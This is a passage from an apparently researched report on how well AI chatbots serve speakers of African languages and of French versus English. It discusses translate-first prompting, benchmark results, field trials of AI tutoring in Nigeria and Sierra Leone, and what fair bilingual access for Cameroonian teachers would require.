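Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has widened in percentage points. But the share in the North has stayed at about 1.75 to 1.8 times the share in the South, so AI use has grown at roughly the same rate in both. The gap in points shows how many more people would have to start using AI to close it, while the ratio shows whether the South is falling behind in relative terms.

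Microsoft names electricity, internet access and digital skills as the main obstacles to AI use in the Global South. According to its first-quarter report, 70.1% of people in the Global North and 48.2% in the South have basic digital skills. Dividing the AI user share by these figures gives about 39 AI users per 100 people with such skills in the North and 32 in the South. The North's rate is then 1.2 times the South's, instead of 1.8 times. The calculation is rough because Microsoft measures AI use only among people aged 15 to 64. The result fits the finding by Misra and colleagues that most of the raw difference between countries has causes other than language. Language could explain part of the remaining difference, but so could prices, the kinds of work people do and errors in Microsoft's estimates.

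### Whether better Korean and Japanese brought more users

Microsoft sees South Korea and Japan as evidence that AI use rises when models improve in the local language. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. According to Microsoft, Koreans used ChatGPT much more after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models.

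Microsoft gives more detail for Japan. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% in Japanese and 70% in English on the MMLU test. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 80% and 89%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to nine. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were two points apart. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% with earlier models to more than 90%. The share of people in Japan who use AI grew by 3.4 points in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the average increase worldwide.

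The timing fits the Korean case better than the Japanese one. Much of the improvement in Japanese came with GPT-4o in 2024, but Microsoft reports the strongest growth in Japan more than a year later. People may need time to notice that a tool has improved, or something other than better Japanese may have drawn them in. GPT-5 improved in many ways, and Microsoft's chart of growth in Japan marks the release of a new image generator alongside those of language models.

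Microsoft also mentions other causes, such as new national policies in Japan. For South Korea, the journalist Hwang lists better Korean models as one factor, along with infrastructure, a national AI strategy and consumers open to the technology.

France is a useful comparison because models had long worked well in French. Rakt (2026), in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*, gives France's share for the second quarter of 2026.

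| | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30.7% | 40.6% | 9.9 | 32% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 24.7% | 5.6 | 29% |
| France | 44.0% | 49.6% | 5.6 | 13% |
| World | 16.3% | 18.8% | 2.5 | 15% |

France gained as many percentage points as Japan, although models had not improved comparably in French. Relative to its starting level, AI use grew at least twice as fast in Japan and South Korea as in France, which gives some support to Microsoft's account. But rapid relative growth is harder where many people already use AI, so use in France would probably have grown more slowly in any case. Russia and El Salvador were also among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and models already worked well in Russian and Spanish.

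No African country was among those 15. Microsoft bases its account partly on MMMLU, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, and the best models have improved greatly in both. If better answers in local languages were enough to bring in many new users, Kenya and Nigeria might be expected to have gained them too. The difference may be that a better model is immediately useful to most Koreans and Japanese, because they have an internet connection, read and write their national language, and do their schoolwork in it. Many Yoruba speakers learned to write in English, and many others have no connection.

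The benefit in Africa may therefore depend on whether people write a language or mainly speak it. Better AI in Swahili could help Tanzanians who already write the language at school and at work, while better AI in Ewondo would mainly help people who speak to their phones. The best models already work well in French, so Francophone Africans may be more likely to start using AI if they get a cheaper connection or a tool designed for their school system than if the models' French improves further.

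## Translation, prompting in English and tools built for African languages

People who get poor answers in an African language can have their questions translated into English, write in English or French themselves, or use a tool made for their language. Translation can help a lot when a model is weak in the user's language, but it fails where software can't translate that language well. With the best current models, a teacher whose French is better than her English gains little by switching to English. Researchers have released a lot of speech data and several adapted models for African languages, but few results from people who use them.

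### How translate-first works

If a teacher types a question in Yoruba, software can translate it into English, have a language model answer in English, and translate the answer into Yoruba. A separate program can do the translation, or the model can do every step if prompted to translate first. The method takes advantage of most models' better knowledge and reasoning in English. The table compares it with the alternatives.

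| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Yoruba | Yoruba | The model misunderstands the question or writes poor Yoruba |
| Translate-first | Yoruba, then English | English, then Yoruba | Either translation changes the meaning |
| Translating only the question | Yoruba, then English | English | The teacher has to read English |
| Writing in a second language | English or French | English or French | The teacher phrases the question badly or misreads the answer |
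| Model adapted to Yoruba | Yoruba | Yoruba | The model writes better Yoruba but may know less than a large chatbot |

Errors add up when a question is translated into English and the answer is translated back. If each translation keeps the meaning 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both keep it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A model that answers 93 of 100 questions correctly in English would then give about 84 correct answers in Yoruba.

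Translate-first therefore beats a direct question only if

t₁ × t₂ > r

where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of meanings that survive each translation, and r is the model's relative score in the user's language. In Yoruba, Anthropic's figures for r are 87.0% for Haiku 5.5 and 98.5% for Fable 5.2. At 90%, translation would help slightly with Haiku and make Fable's answers worse. The comparison is a little unfair to translate-first, because relative scores come from multiple-choice tests and don't include the mistakes a model makes when it writes Yoruba.

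Longer answers are more likely to contain a translation error. If each sentence has a 95% chance of keeping its meaning in translation, all ten sentences of a short lesson plan will keep their meaning only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A teacher who reads English or French well can avoid translating the answer by asking for it in that language.

### What IrokoBench found in 2024

*IrokoBench* tested the effect of translating questions into English before a model answers them, using models that companies have since replaced. Professional translators put English test questions into 17 African languages. Sixteen models answered the questions in those languages, and then again after NLLB-200, a translation program from Meta, had turned them back into English. The tasks were school maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The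 table shows average scores for seven of the models across the three tasks and 16 of the languages.

| Model | Asked in African languages | Asked after translation into English | Change | Original English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 25.6 | 45.4 | +19.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 46.5 | +12.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1 | 48.0 | +10.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 49.7 | +4.7 | 84.7 |
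| Claude Opus | 42.3 | 45.6 | +3.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 49.1 | −9.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 49.6 | −9.4 | 86.9 |

Translation mainly helped the larger models that relied heavily on English, and it hurt the two that were already best in African languages. Aya-101, a model trained on 101 languages, rose only from 28.6 to 29.7. All seven models in the table scored between 45 and 50 after translation, although they scored between 72 and 87 on the original English questions. The translation program was probably the main limit, because even a strong model cannot recover information lost in a bad translation.

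The effect also differed between languages. When the knowledge questions were in English, GPT-4o's score rose from 33.6% to 43.8% for Ewe but fell from 37.8% to 32.0% for Wolof. Gemma and Llama gained for nearly every language, but only about one point for Wolof. The researchers think NLLB-200 translates Wolof poorly.

The test probably makes translation look better than it would in practice. The questions were originally in English, so translating them from Ewe into English brings back much of the original wording, whereas a question a teacher writes in Ewe has no English original. The models also had to answer with only a number, a letter or a label, so the test did not measure errors in translating answers back.

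### Newer tests of translate-first

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-v3.1, a Chinese model, which translated the questions itself. They used Global-MMLU in ten languages, none of them French. They also reported how often at least one of the two methods gave the right answer, so readers can calculate how many answers translation corrected and how many it made wrong.

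| Per 100 questions | German | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked directly | 84.6 | 86.4 | 71.7 | 39.0 |
| Right after translation into English | 85.5 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 61.6 |
| Wrong answers that translation corrected | 6.6 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 33.8 |
| Right answers that translation spoiled | 5.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 11.2 |

In German and Spanish, translation corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, while in Yoruba it corrected three times as many as it made wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that guesses both times may be right only once.

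The size of the Yoruba gain is uncertain. In Korean, the model got 36.1% right when asked directly and 84.8% after translation. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Korean is badly underrepresented in the training data, but Korean has far more digital text than Yoruba. A more likely cause of the low direct score is that the model didn't give its answers in the form the scoring software expected. If this also happened in Yoruba, part of the 22.6-point gain doesn't reflect how well the model understands the language.

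A poor translation can still be useful. Wu and colleagues ranked the questions by how closely their translations matched the original English. In the worst-matching tenth, translation raised accuracy from 53.2% to 67.3%, more than the average gain. Most of these questions were in low-resource languages, in which the model did badly without translation.

They also trained a small program to choose between the direct and the translated answer for each question. It averaged 82.3%, only 0.6 points more than always translating, and it roughly doubles the cost because it needs both answers before it can choose.

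Translation can also remove clues to where a question comes from. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models in 14 languages on questions about everyday situations in different cultures. Accuracy was 36.4% with English translations, 8.08% lower than with the original wording. A teacher who asks about a local ceremony may get a better answer by asking in the language people use for it, if the model works in that language.

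In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian and told them to reason in English, then translate the answer back. This raised the scores of bilingual models by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points but did not help models trained mainly on English. *IrokoBench* found the largest gains in English-centred models, but there a separate program did the translating. In Beibitkhan's test, the models had to understand and write Kazakh themselves, which English-centred models may do poorly. With 50 questions, a gain of 2.2 points equals about one more correct answer.

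### Translating answers into Hausa and Fongbe

Translating the answer back into the user's language is often the hardest step, because models write African languages much worse than they understand them, as Azime and colleagues showed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compares translation from English into Hausa and into Fongbe, which 2.3 million people speak, mainly in Benin. For each language, three evaluators rated translations of 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them.

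| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The lowest possible rating was 1, so two of the three models produced almost nothing usable in Fongbe. Gemini was the best model in Fongbe but the worst in Hausa, and the best model in Hausa was close to the worst in Fongbe, so a company that chose a model by its Hausa results would have made a poor choice for Benin.

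Like Yoruba, Fongbe marks tone with accents. According to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), earlier evaluations found that models often got these marks wrong or left them out. Readers then have to guess more words, and few people have practice reading Fongbe. The evaluators recruited for Fongbe spoke it very well but rated their own reading at 3.0 out of 5 and their writing at 2.0.

The ratings come from a small number of people and sentences, and the models are no longer the newest. Hausa was also far ahead in automatic scores on up to 10,000 sentences, but these scores are less reliable. Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 of the Fongbe reference translations and found that 32% were religious texts and some were in the wrong language, including Chinese.

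The study also covers only translation from English, while most schools in Benin teach in French. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) lists a collection of 117,000 matching French and Fongbe sentences that developers could use for translation from French. The survey lists only about 170,000 words of other Fongbe text, most of it religious.

### Should a bilingual teacher ask in French or English?

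The teacher in Yaoundé writes French well and English with difficulty. By the earlier estimate from Anthropic's scores, even the small model Haiku 5.5 would give her only about two more wrong answers per hundred in French than a fluent English speaker would get in English. She would do better in French if her weaker English caused more than two errors per hundred questions, either because the model misunderstood her or because she misread its answers.

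Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens to teachers like her. In the Bertoua pilot, some French-speaking teachers struggled to follow the English lessons, so the risk is probably well above 2% for some of them. For a teacher who reads and writes English easily, the difference is too small to matter, and she can choose the language she needs the result in.

Machine-translating her French question into English is not clearly better than asking it in French. In *IrokoBench*, GPT-4o answered 83.2% of the knowledge questions correctly in French and 87.4% in the original English, but only 76.4% when NLLB-200 translated the French questions into English. A perfect translation would have raised its French score by about four points, but NLLB-200's lowered it by almost seven. Today's models probably translate French better than NLLB-200 did, but the gap between their French and English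 scores is also smaller, so translation can help less.

The language of the instructions matters little when a model knows both languages well. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on translating a Spanish news text into Chinese, with instructions in English, Spanish or Chinese. The average quality scores were 8.33, 8.33 and 8.20. Explaining the translation's purpose in the prompt made more difference than the prompt's language. A teacher writing in French would probably gain more from naming the class, syllabus and lesson length than from translating a vague request into English.

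Maths may be an exception. On *IrokoBench*'s school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 84.0% in English and 68.8% in French, and Gemma 2 27B scored 85.6% and 80.0%. The models had to write out their solutions, whereas current French scores come mostly from multiple-choice tests. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a teacher who uses a small or free model for calculations should check the results in either language.

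A French-speaking teacher who reads English better than she writes it can ask in French and request the answer in English, for example when she needs an English text for a colleague in Bamenda. Even if her strongest language is Ewondo, French is the safer choice for written questions, because no standard test of AI models covers Ewondo.

### Models adapted to African languages

Developers can also train an existing model further. *AfriqueLLM* did this with open models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, using about 26 billion tokens in total. The adapted models cover 20 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Kinyarwanda but not Wolof, Ewe or Ewondo, and anyone can download them. The table shows average scores in African languages for versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B.

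| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Translation | School maths | Knowledge questions | Judging whether a sentence follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Trained further on ordinary text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Same text plus code, maths and machine-translated text | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Google's chat version, without further training | 47.8 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 40.2 |

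Training the model on ordinary text in African languages improved translation by 13 points but slightly lowered its maths and knowledge scores. The team thinks the model lost some of its earlier skills as it was trained on large amounts of less varied web text. Adding code, maths and texts that GPT-4.1 had translated into African languages raised the maths score by seven points.

However, Google's own chat version did better in maths than any adapted version, although it translated much worse. The team did not train the adapted models to follow instructions, so they are not chatbots, and a school could not give one to teachers without further work.

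Smaller models can be useful for a single task. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a small version of Llama, with about a billion parameters, trained to translate 31 African languages. On a measure of how many letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, it scored 46.8 in Twi and 30.9 in Yoruba, compared with 31.5 and 21.1 for Google Translate. These scores are low, and the measure does not show whether a reader would understand the translations.

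### Speech data for African languages

In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) released recordings in 27 African languages that Google had collected with universities and companies in Africa. The African partners led the collection and own the data. To get natural speech, they asked people to describe pictures. The collection has about 14,100 hours of this speech in 19 languages, including Ewe, Lingala and Fula. Paid local experts transcribed about 2,340 of those hours. The collection also has 247 hours of studio recordings for building artificial voices.

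The team then trained three speech recognition systems on the transcribed recordings and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The average word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper fell from 122.5% to 51.2%, and that of Gemma 3n, a small Google model, fell from 98.1% to 43.4%. The rate for Meta's MMS, which was designed for many languages, fell from 51.2% to 42.3%, although the starting figure excludes two languages that MMS did not support.

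The data greatly improved the weakest systems, but all three still got at least 40% of words wrong. Many mistakes affected only part of a word, since the letter error rates were between 12% and 21%. These systems were trained on descriptions of pictures, and a teacher's questions about lesson planning would use different words.

Local groups also collect data. RobotsMali, a laboratory in Bamako, describes 612 hours of spontaneous Bambara speech in a paper in the proceedings of the *7th Workshop on African Natural Language Processing* (2026). The previous open collection had 30 hours. Software produced part of the transcriptions, because few Bambara speakers write the language, and those who do can't write it quickly. Building speech software for a mainly spoken language therefore requires trained writers.

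### Is more data the only solution?

Misra and colleagues estimated that a low-resource language reduces the number of AI users in a country by about a fifth. They argue that there is "no workaround" for missing training data, and that without enough of it, models cannot perform even reasonably well in a language.

Developers can do a lot with knowledge that a model already has in English. Translation raised DeepSeek's Yoruba score from 39.0% to 61.6% without any new Yoruba text, and longer thinking added 12 to 13 points in Yoruba in OpenAI's open models. *AfriqueLLM* improved maths in African languages with computer code, English maths texts and machine translations, after adding ordinary text had not helped.

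These methods still depend on data in the language. GPT-4.1 could translate maths problems into Yoruba only because it had already learned Yoruba. For languages with very little text, such as Fongbe, translation is too poor to give users the answer in their own language, and machine-translated training text would teach the model mistakes. Adjovi and colleagues advise against using such translations as training data for Fongbe but consider them usable for Hausa if someone filters out the bad ones.

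Misra and colleagues are therefore right about languages with almost no digital text, but too strict about those with a moderate amount, such as Yoruba. The amount of data needed may also fall as methods improve. Francophone teachers with an English-only tool usually need a French version, which requires no new training data.

### LINGUA Africa and what it funds

LINGUA Africa is one of the main new programmes for such data and tools. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds and supports African language technology, started it in May 2026 with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026), projects could apply for $50,000 to $250,000 and for computing credits. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from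 64 countries, with 85% of applications coming from Africa. The programme chose 26 projects, about one in 30 applications.

Together, the projects receive less than $6.5 million in cash. They would receive that amount if every project got the maximum grant, but some get only computing power, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a separate grant of about $5 million over 40 months for language models and tools meant to serve a billion people, or about half a US cent per person.

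The successful projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. The table lists some projects that concern the countries and languages discussed so far, and one for primary schools.

| Country | Languages | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | Ghomálá', Medumba, Fe'efe'e | Collection of community speech |
| Senegal | Wolof, Pulaar | Open speech and text for people who did not go to school |
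| Ghana | Twi, Ga, Ewe | Language data for clinics |
| Sierra Leone | Krio | Open speech and text; a separate project for remote health care |
| Ethiopia | Awngi | Text and speech for primary schools |

The organisers announced the awards in August 2026, so the projects are still plans. Most concern health or farming, and none is a teaching tool for Cameroon. The Cameroonian project covers three languages of the western highlands, but not Ewondo, Duala or Bassaa. Its recordings could help developers build speech software for those three languages, but a chatbot would also need to understand the questions and give useful answers.

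### Tutoring with Copilot in Nigeria

Field studies of AI tools in African schools have mostly used English. The strongest, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), evaluated an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, for the World Bank. First-year senior secondary students, usually about 15 years old, practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Students worked in pairs at a computer. A teacher gave them a first prompt based on the curriculum and then helped them stay on topic.

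In nine public schools, 52% of eligible students volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 657 volunteers to the programme and 671 to a comparison group that had no extra sessions. Both groups were to take a written test of English, digital skills and knowledge about AI at the end.

The programme raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile. Scores on the whole test rose by 0.31 standard deviations. Scores on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year, rose by 0.21, so the students learned more than how to answer the programme's own questions.

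Only 422 students from the programme group (64%) and 337 from the comparison group (50%) took the final test. This could distort the result if weaker students were more likely to stay away in one group than in the other, though the effect remained positive under the cautious assumptions the researchers tried. One large school also accounted for much of the effect. Without that school, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the margin of error just included zero.

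Students in the programme got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, while the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the trial measures the effect of the whole programme and not just the chatbot. A comparison with 18 hours of ordinary tutoring would show how much Copilot contributed. The estimate that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations is much less certain, because it assumes that every further session helps as much as the early ones did. De Simone and colleagues have published their data and code.

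The trial did not compare languages. The students were learning English, so practice in English was an obvious advantage. The result does not show whether a maths tutor would work better in English or in a language that students speak at home, or whether Francophone students would gain as much from a tutor in French.

### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

Björkegren and colleagues also tracked use of their English-only WhatsApp chatbot by 469 teachers and head teachers, who sent 40,350 messages over 17 months. In about 69% of conversations, teachers asked for facts or explanations of concepts, and 11% concerned lesson plans or tests. The median teacher sent about three messages a month, while the most active tenth sent at least 21. About 70% used the chatbot in the first month, and roughly a quarter were still active in the 17th month.

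The researchers also tested the quality of the answers by showing 25 teachers from several countries a sample of 100 questions, each with either the chatbot's answer or the text of a Google result, without saying which it was. On a five-point scale, the teachers rated the chatbot's answers 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness than the Google results. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages. The teachers were not Sierra Leonean, so they may have missed answers that did not fit local schools. The study did not test whether pupils learned more.

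Like the Nigerian trial, this study did not compare languages, but Björkegren and colleagues report that some teachers in early trials struggled to write questions the chatbot could answer well, and that training helped. These teachers may have needed practice with chatbots or found it hard to describe a classroom problem in written English. A version that accepted spoken Krio could help distinguish between these explanations. One of the LINGUA Africa projects aims to collect the recordings developers would need to build it.

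## What fair access would mean for bilingual educators

A training chatbot gives English- and French-speaking teachers fair access if both groups can use all of it, get material of the same quality, spend the same amount of money and effort, and have the same influence over its content. A chatbot can meet some of these conditions but not others. Suppose a charity in Cameroon offers 30 lessons on WhatsApp to 1,000 primary school teachers, 800 in the Francophone school system and 200 in the Anglophone one.

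### Four tests for one chatbot

The same availability means that every teacher can do everything the programme requires in the official language she works in best. This covers registration, lessons, assignments, the certificate and help from staff. The charity can measure availability by the share of teachers who finish, but it has to count Francophone and Anglophone teachers separately. If 85% of the Francophone teachers finish but only 40% of the Anglophone teachers do, the overall figure is still 76%.

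Equal quality means that a lesson or an answer is as correct, clear and suited to the teacher's class in one language as in the other. A lesson in perfect French falls short if it prepares Francophone pupils for the Anglophone exam. Harmful answers also count against quality, and Daepp and Slaughter warn that some groups may suffer more harm from AI even after they gain access and skills.

Using generative AI takes data, time and effort. If a teacher needs 30 minutes for a lesson in her stronger language and 45 minutes in her weaker one, the 30 lessons take her seven and a half hours longer in the weaker language. Usage limits can also favour one language. Suppose the charity gives each teacher 100,000 tokens a month for open questions. At 1,500 tokens per exchange in English and 36% more in French, this allows 66 exchanges in English but only 49 in French. A limit on the number of questions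 would give both groups the same allowance, and the charity would pay for the extra tokens used in French.

Fair access would also mean that teachers from both school systems help choose topics, check drafts and get mistakes corrected. Lessons in the Bertoua pilot followed the training organisation's curriculum. Cannanure and colleagues report that teachers wanted to contribute local examples to shared datasets. Björkegren and colleagues instructed the chatbot in Sierra Leone to follow teaching advice from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, and to assume that classrooms had few resources. They published the full instructions and the code, so a ministry elsewhere could change both.

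If the charity writes its lessons in English and adds a French menu, a Francophone teacher can register, choose a course and ask for help in French, but she still has to read the lessons in English. The charity can still advertise the tool as bilingual. The table compares this version with four others from the point of view of Francophone teachers. In the first three versions, English-speaking staff write and approve all the lessons.

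| Version of the chatbot | Same availability | Same quality | Same cost and effort | Same influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French menu, English lessons | Partly | No | No | No |
| Unchecked machine translation into French | Yes | Unknown | Probably | No |
| Good translation of lessons for Anglophone schools | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Separate lessons by teachers from each school system | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
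| General chatbot built on a leading model | Yes | Nearly | Nearly | Yes, because neither group has any |

The general chatbot passes the influence test only because neither group can influence it. A tool could also pass all four tests by being equally useless to everyone. Philosophers call closing a gap by making the better-off worse off "levelling down", and it is a common objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The charity therefore also needs a minimum standard, such as 90% of answers being correct in each language.

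### The argument for serving both official languages

The argument that a publicly supported tool should work equally well in English and French has four premises:

1. The state should not give people a worse service because they use one official language and not the other.
2. A training chatbot that the state pays for, requires or recommends is such a service.
3. Teachers who can use the chatbot only in their weaker official language get a worse service.
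4. The tool's sponsor can remove most of this difference at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, the sponsor should offer the tool equally well in both languages.

Cameroon's constitution gives English and French equal status, which supports the first premise. Whether this obliges a ministry to offer a chatbot in both languages is a question for lawyers. The moral claim is simpler, since teachers in both school systems do the same job for the same state.

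The second premise depends on how optional the tool is. A charity that offers extra lessons to volunteers may choose to work in one language, just as it may choose to work in one town. That changes if the ministry recommends the tool or counts the certificate towards promotion, because teachers who can't follow the lessons would then miss a public benefit that their colleagues receive.

The third premise has the weakest evidence. Nobody measured how much the French-speaking teachers in Bertoua learned from the English lessons. A teacher who prefers French may still learn well from a short, plain English text. The premise is more convincing for open chatbots and written assignments, because most people find it harder to write in a second language than to read in one.

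Whether the fourth premise holds depends mainly on the number of users. If it takes three hours to translate a lesson and have a Francophone teacher check it, 30 lessons take 90 hours. That is almost two hours per teacher in a pilot with 50 teachers, but about one minute per teacher in a programme with 5,000. Running costs matter even less. At the prices used earlier, French adds $2.70 to the cost of 1,000 exchanges. A small pilot may have good reason to start in one language, but a national programme would find it hard to justify leaving out a language because of cost.

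### Objections to equal treatment

The most practical objection to translating lessons is that a ministry with a limited budget might help teachers more by paying for their mobile data. This is a good reason to compare the two options, but it does not favour an English-only tool in Cameroon, where many more people can read French than English. A ministry there that could afford only one version would reach more teachers in French.

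The budget objection threatens Anglophone teachers more because there are fewer of them. In the charity's programme, 90 hours of work on a French version comes to about 7 minutes per Francophone teacher, while the same work on an English version comes to 27 minutes per Anglophone teacher. A ministry that looked only at the work per teacher would drop English. Equal status for the two languages protects Anglophone teachers from being excluded on that basis.

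New tools and technical documentation often appear in English first, but a primary school teacher doesn't need technical documentation, and the best current models answer almost as well in French. This weakens the argument that teachers will need English anyway because it is the common language of AI. The argument is stronger for a course that trains software developers.

Equal treatment of the official languages also leaves out people who read neither. Misra and colleagues' comparison of AI use hides this group by labelling the whole country as French-speaking. The omission matters less for a teacher-training tool, because teachers had to qualify in English or French. It matters much more for a chatbot that gives parents school information or helps young children to read, which would need to work in other languages too.

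### Four remedies and their costs

The strongest argument for putting the official languages first is that it can work now. Models already write English and French well, nobody has to collect new data, and teachers can check the results. The drawback is that public money again goes to languages that already have a lot of text, while other languages may wait indefinitely. Official status alone does not prevent this, as Adebara and colleagues showed with Swahili at the African Union.

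Putting African languages first would help the people current tools serve worst. Companies have little commercial reason to build tools for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, so public money may be the only source of funding. Speech tools in home languages could also reach people who never learned to read.

However, the work is slow and expensive. According to Azime and colleagues, 53 of the 341 active Wikipedia editions are in African languages, and together they contain less than 5% of its articles. Giving each of Cameroon's roughly 250 home languages $250,000, the largest LINGUA Africa grant, would cost $62.5 million. That would pay for data collection but probably not for working chatbots. By comparison, van der Meer, Mare and Musoni (2025), in *AI in African education*, say the African Union's digital education strategy for 2023–2028 needs $60 million for the whole continent,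 and that it is unclear which budgets would provide it. A government would therefore have to choose a few languages, which is politically difficult where none has a majority.

More English teaching would have lasting benefits beyond the use of chatbots. Francophone teachers who learn English can read more research, apply for more jobs and scholarships, and work more easily with colleagues in Bamenda or Nigeria. AI tutoring, as in the Copilot programme in Nigeria, may make learning cheaper. The main drawback is the time it takes. A working teacher may need years to learn enough English to discuss her lessons in it, and an English-only tool would be of little use to her in the meantime.

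Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating low use of AI in some languages as a lack of skill, because this puts the burden on users to learn a high-resource language. They want governments and developers to prioritize access in people's own languages, alongside internet connections and education. Learning English has other benefits, which is a reason to offer English lessons but not to make a course on teaching fractions depend on English. If it seems unfair to make the 200 Anglophone teachers learn French before they can use the chatbot, it is also unfair to make Francophone teachers learn English.

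Cameroon's government could run translation as a public service for schools. Staff would translate syllabuses, official rules and lessons, and maintain a list of school terms in English and French. One team could then support many AI tools, including commercial ones whose makers have no plans to adapt them to Cameroon. The service would also put more Cameroonian documents online in both languages, so chatbots that search the web would have more local sources to cite.

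This service would need permanent staff to keep up with syllabus changes, and its mistakes would carry official authority. Teachers would still have to adapt translated lessons to their own exams. Quality in home languages would vary as widely as it did between Hausa and Fongbe.

These remedies can be combined. For the charity's 1,000 teachers, lessons in both official languages are the quickest improvement. Recordings in one or two home languages would take longer and would help teachers more in their work with pupils and parents than in their own training.

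### What the African Union has promised

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in July 2024, describes generative models in English as a threat to Africa's cultures and languages. The African Union promises to support AI in local African languages, including by digitising languages with few resources, and recommends education tools that deal with language diversity. These commitments concern African languages and do not cover equal service in English and French.

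The African Union also plans to help its members set up procedures to check AI systems before schools adopt them. A ministry could include the four tests in such a procedure. It would then have a reason to reject a tool that works for only one group of teachers, or to make the supplier improve it.

The strategy has a timetable but no target for languages. Preparation takes place in 2025 and 2026, a review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The African Union plans an AI readiness index and an online progress dashboard, and it expects governments to evaluate their own budgets and targets. The 2027 review could add figures such as the number of languages in which teachers can use publicly funded tools. Van der Meer and colleagues say that AI use in African education seems to have moved faster than policy, so many tools may be in schools before these checks exist.

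### What Cameroon has promised

Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications presented a national AI strategy in July 2025. One of its seven parts covers multilingual AI, according to *Cameroon’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (SNIA)* (OECD, 2026), a summary that the government's contact point submitted to an OECD policy database. The government plans a local language model called "GPT Cameroon", research on national languages and the collection of voice recordings.

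Cameroon's government wants to train 4,000 people a year, or 60,000 in the 15 years to 2040. It also aims for 12,000 jobs and a contribution from AI of 0.8% to 1.2% of national income. Cameroon Online's *Cameroon Unveils Seven-Pillar AI Strategy to Become Africa’s Leading Hub by 2040* adds that 40% of the trainees should be women and that the country should develop 12 AI products of its own. The government could meet all these targets with tools that work only in French.

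Cameroon's national commission on bilingualism could check AI tools for schools. When it visited Bamenda, it explained the law on the two official languages to education officials, Emmanuel reports. On such visits it could ask which AI tools schools use and in which languages.

### What the Francophonie has promised

At their summit in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, on 15 and 16 November 2026, French-speaking governments called for inclusive AI because biased algorithms can harm the most vulnerable people (OIF, *Déclaration de Phnom Penh*, 2026). They also stressed the strategic value of good data from French-speaking countries for AI that represents their diversity. In a separate text on culture, the OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), they expressed concern that digital technology could make languages more uniform. These passages contain no targets or deadlines.

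Some earlier commitments are more specific. In the OIF's *Appel de Villers-Cotterêts* (2024), governments asked digital platforms to publish their terms of use in clear French and in as many local, national and official languages of member countries as possible. The declaration from the same summit, quoted in the French Ministère de la Culture's *Sommet de Villers-Cotterêts pour l’intelligence artificielle des francophones*, calls for solutions that include training generative AI in French. The OIF's 2023 guide to a 2022 declaration, *Déclaration sur la langue française dans la diversité linguistique de la Francophonie*, lists better teacher training and digital education among the commitments of all member governments.

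The Francophonie has had trouble following up on such plans before. In its digital strategy, OIF (2021) acknowledged that the previous one had shown the need for sustained follow-up and effective coordination. Its aims also differ from Cameroon's, so a French-only tool could meet the Francophonie's aims and still fail Anglophone teachers in Bamenda.

The table shows how an outsider could check the main promises on language.

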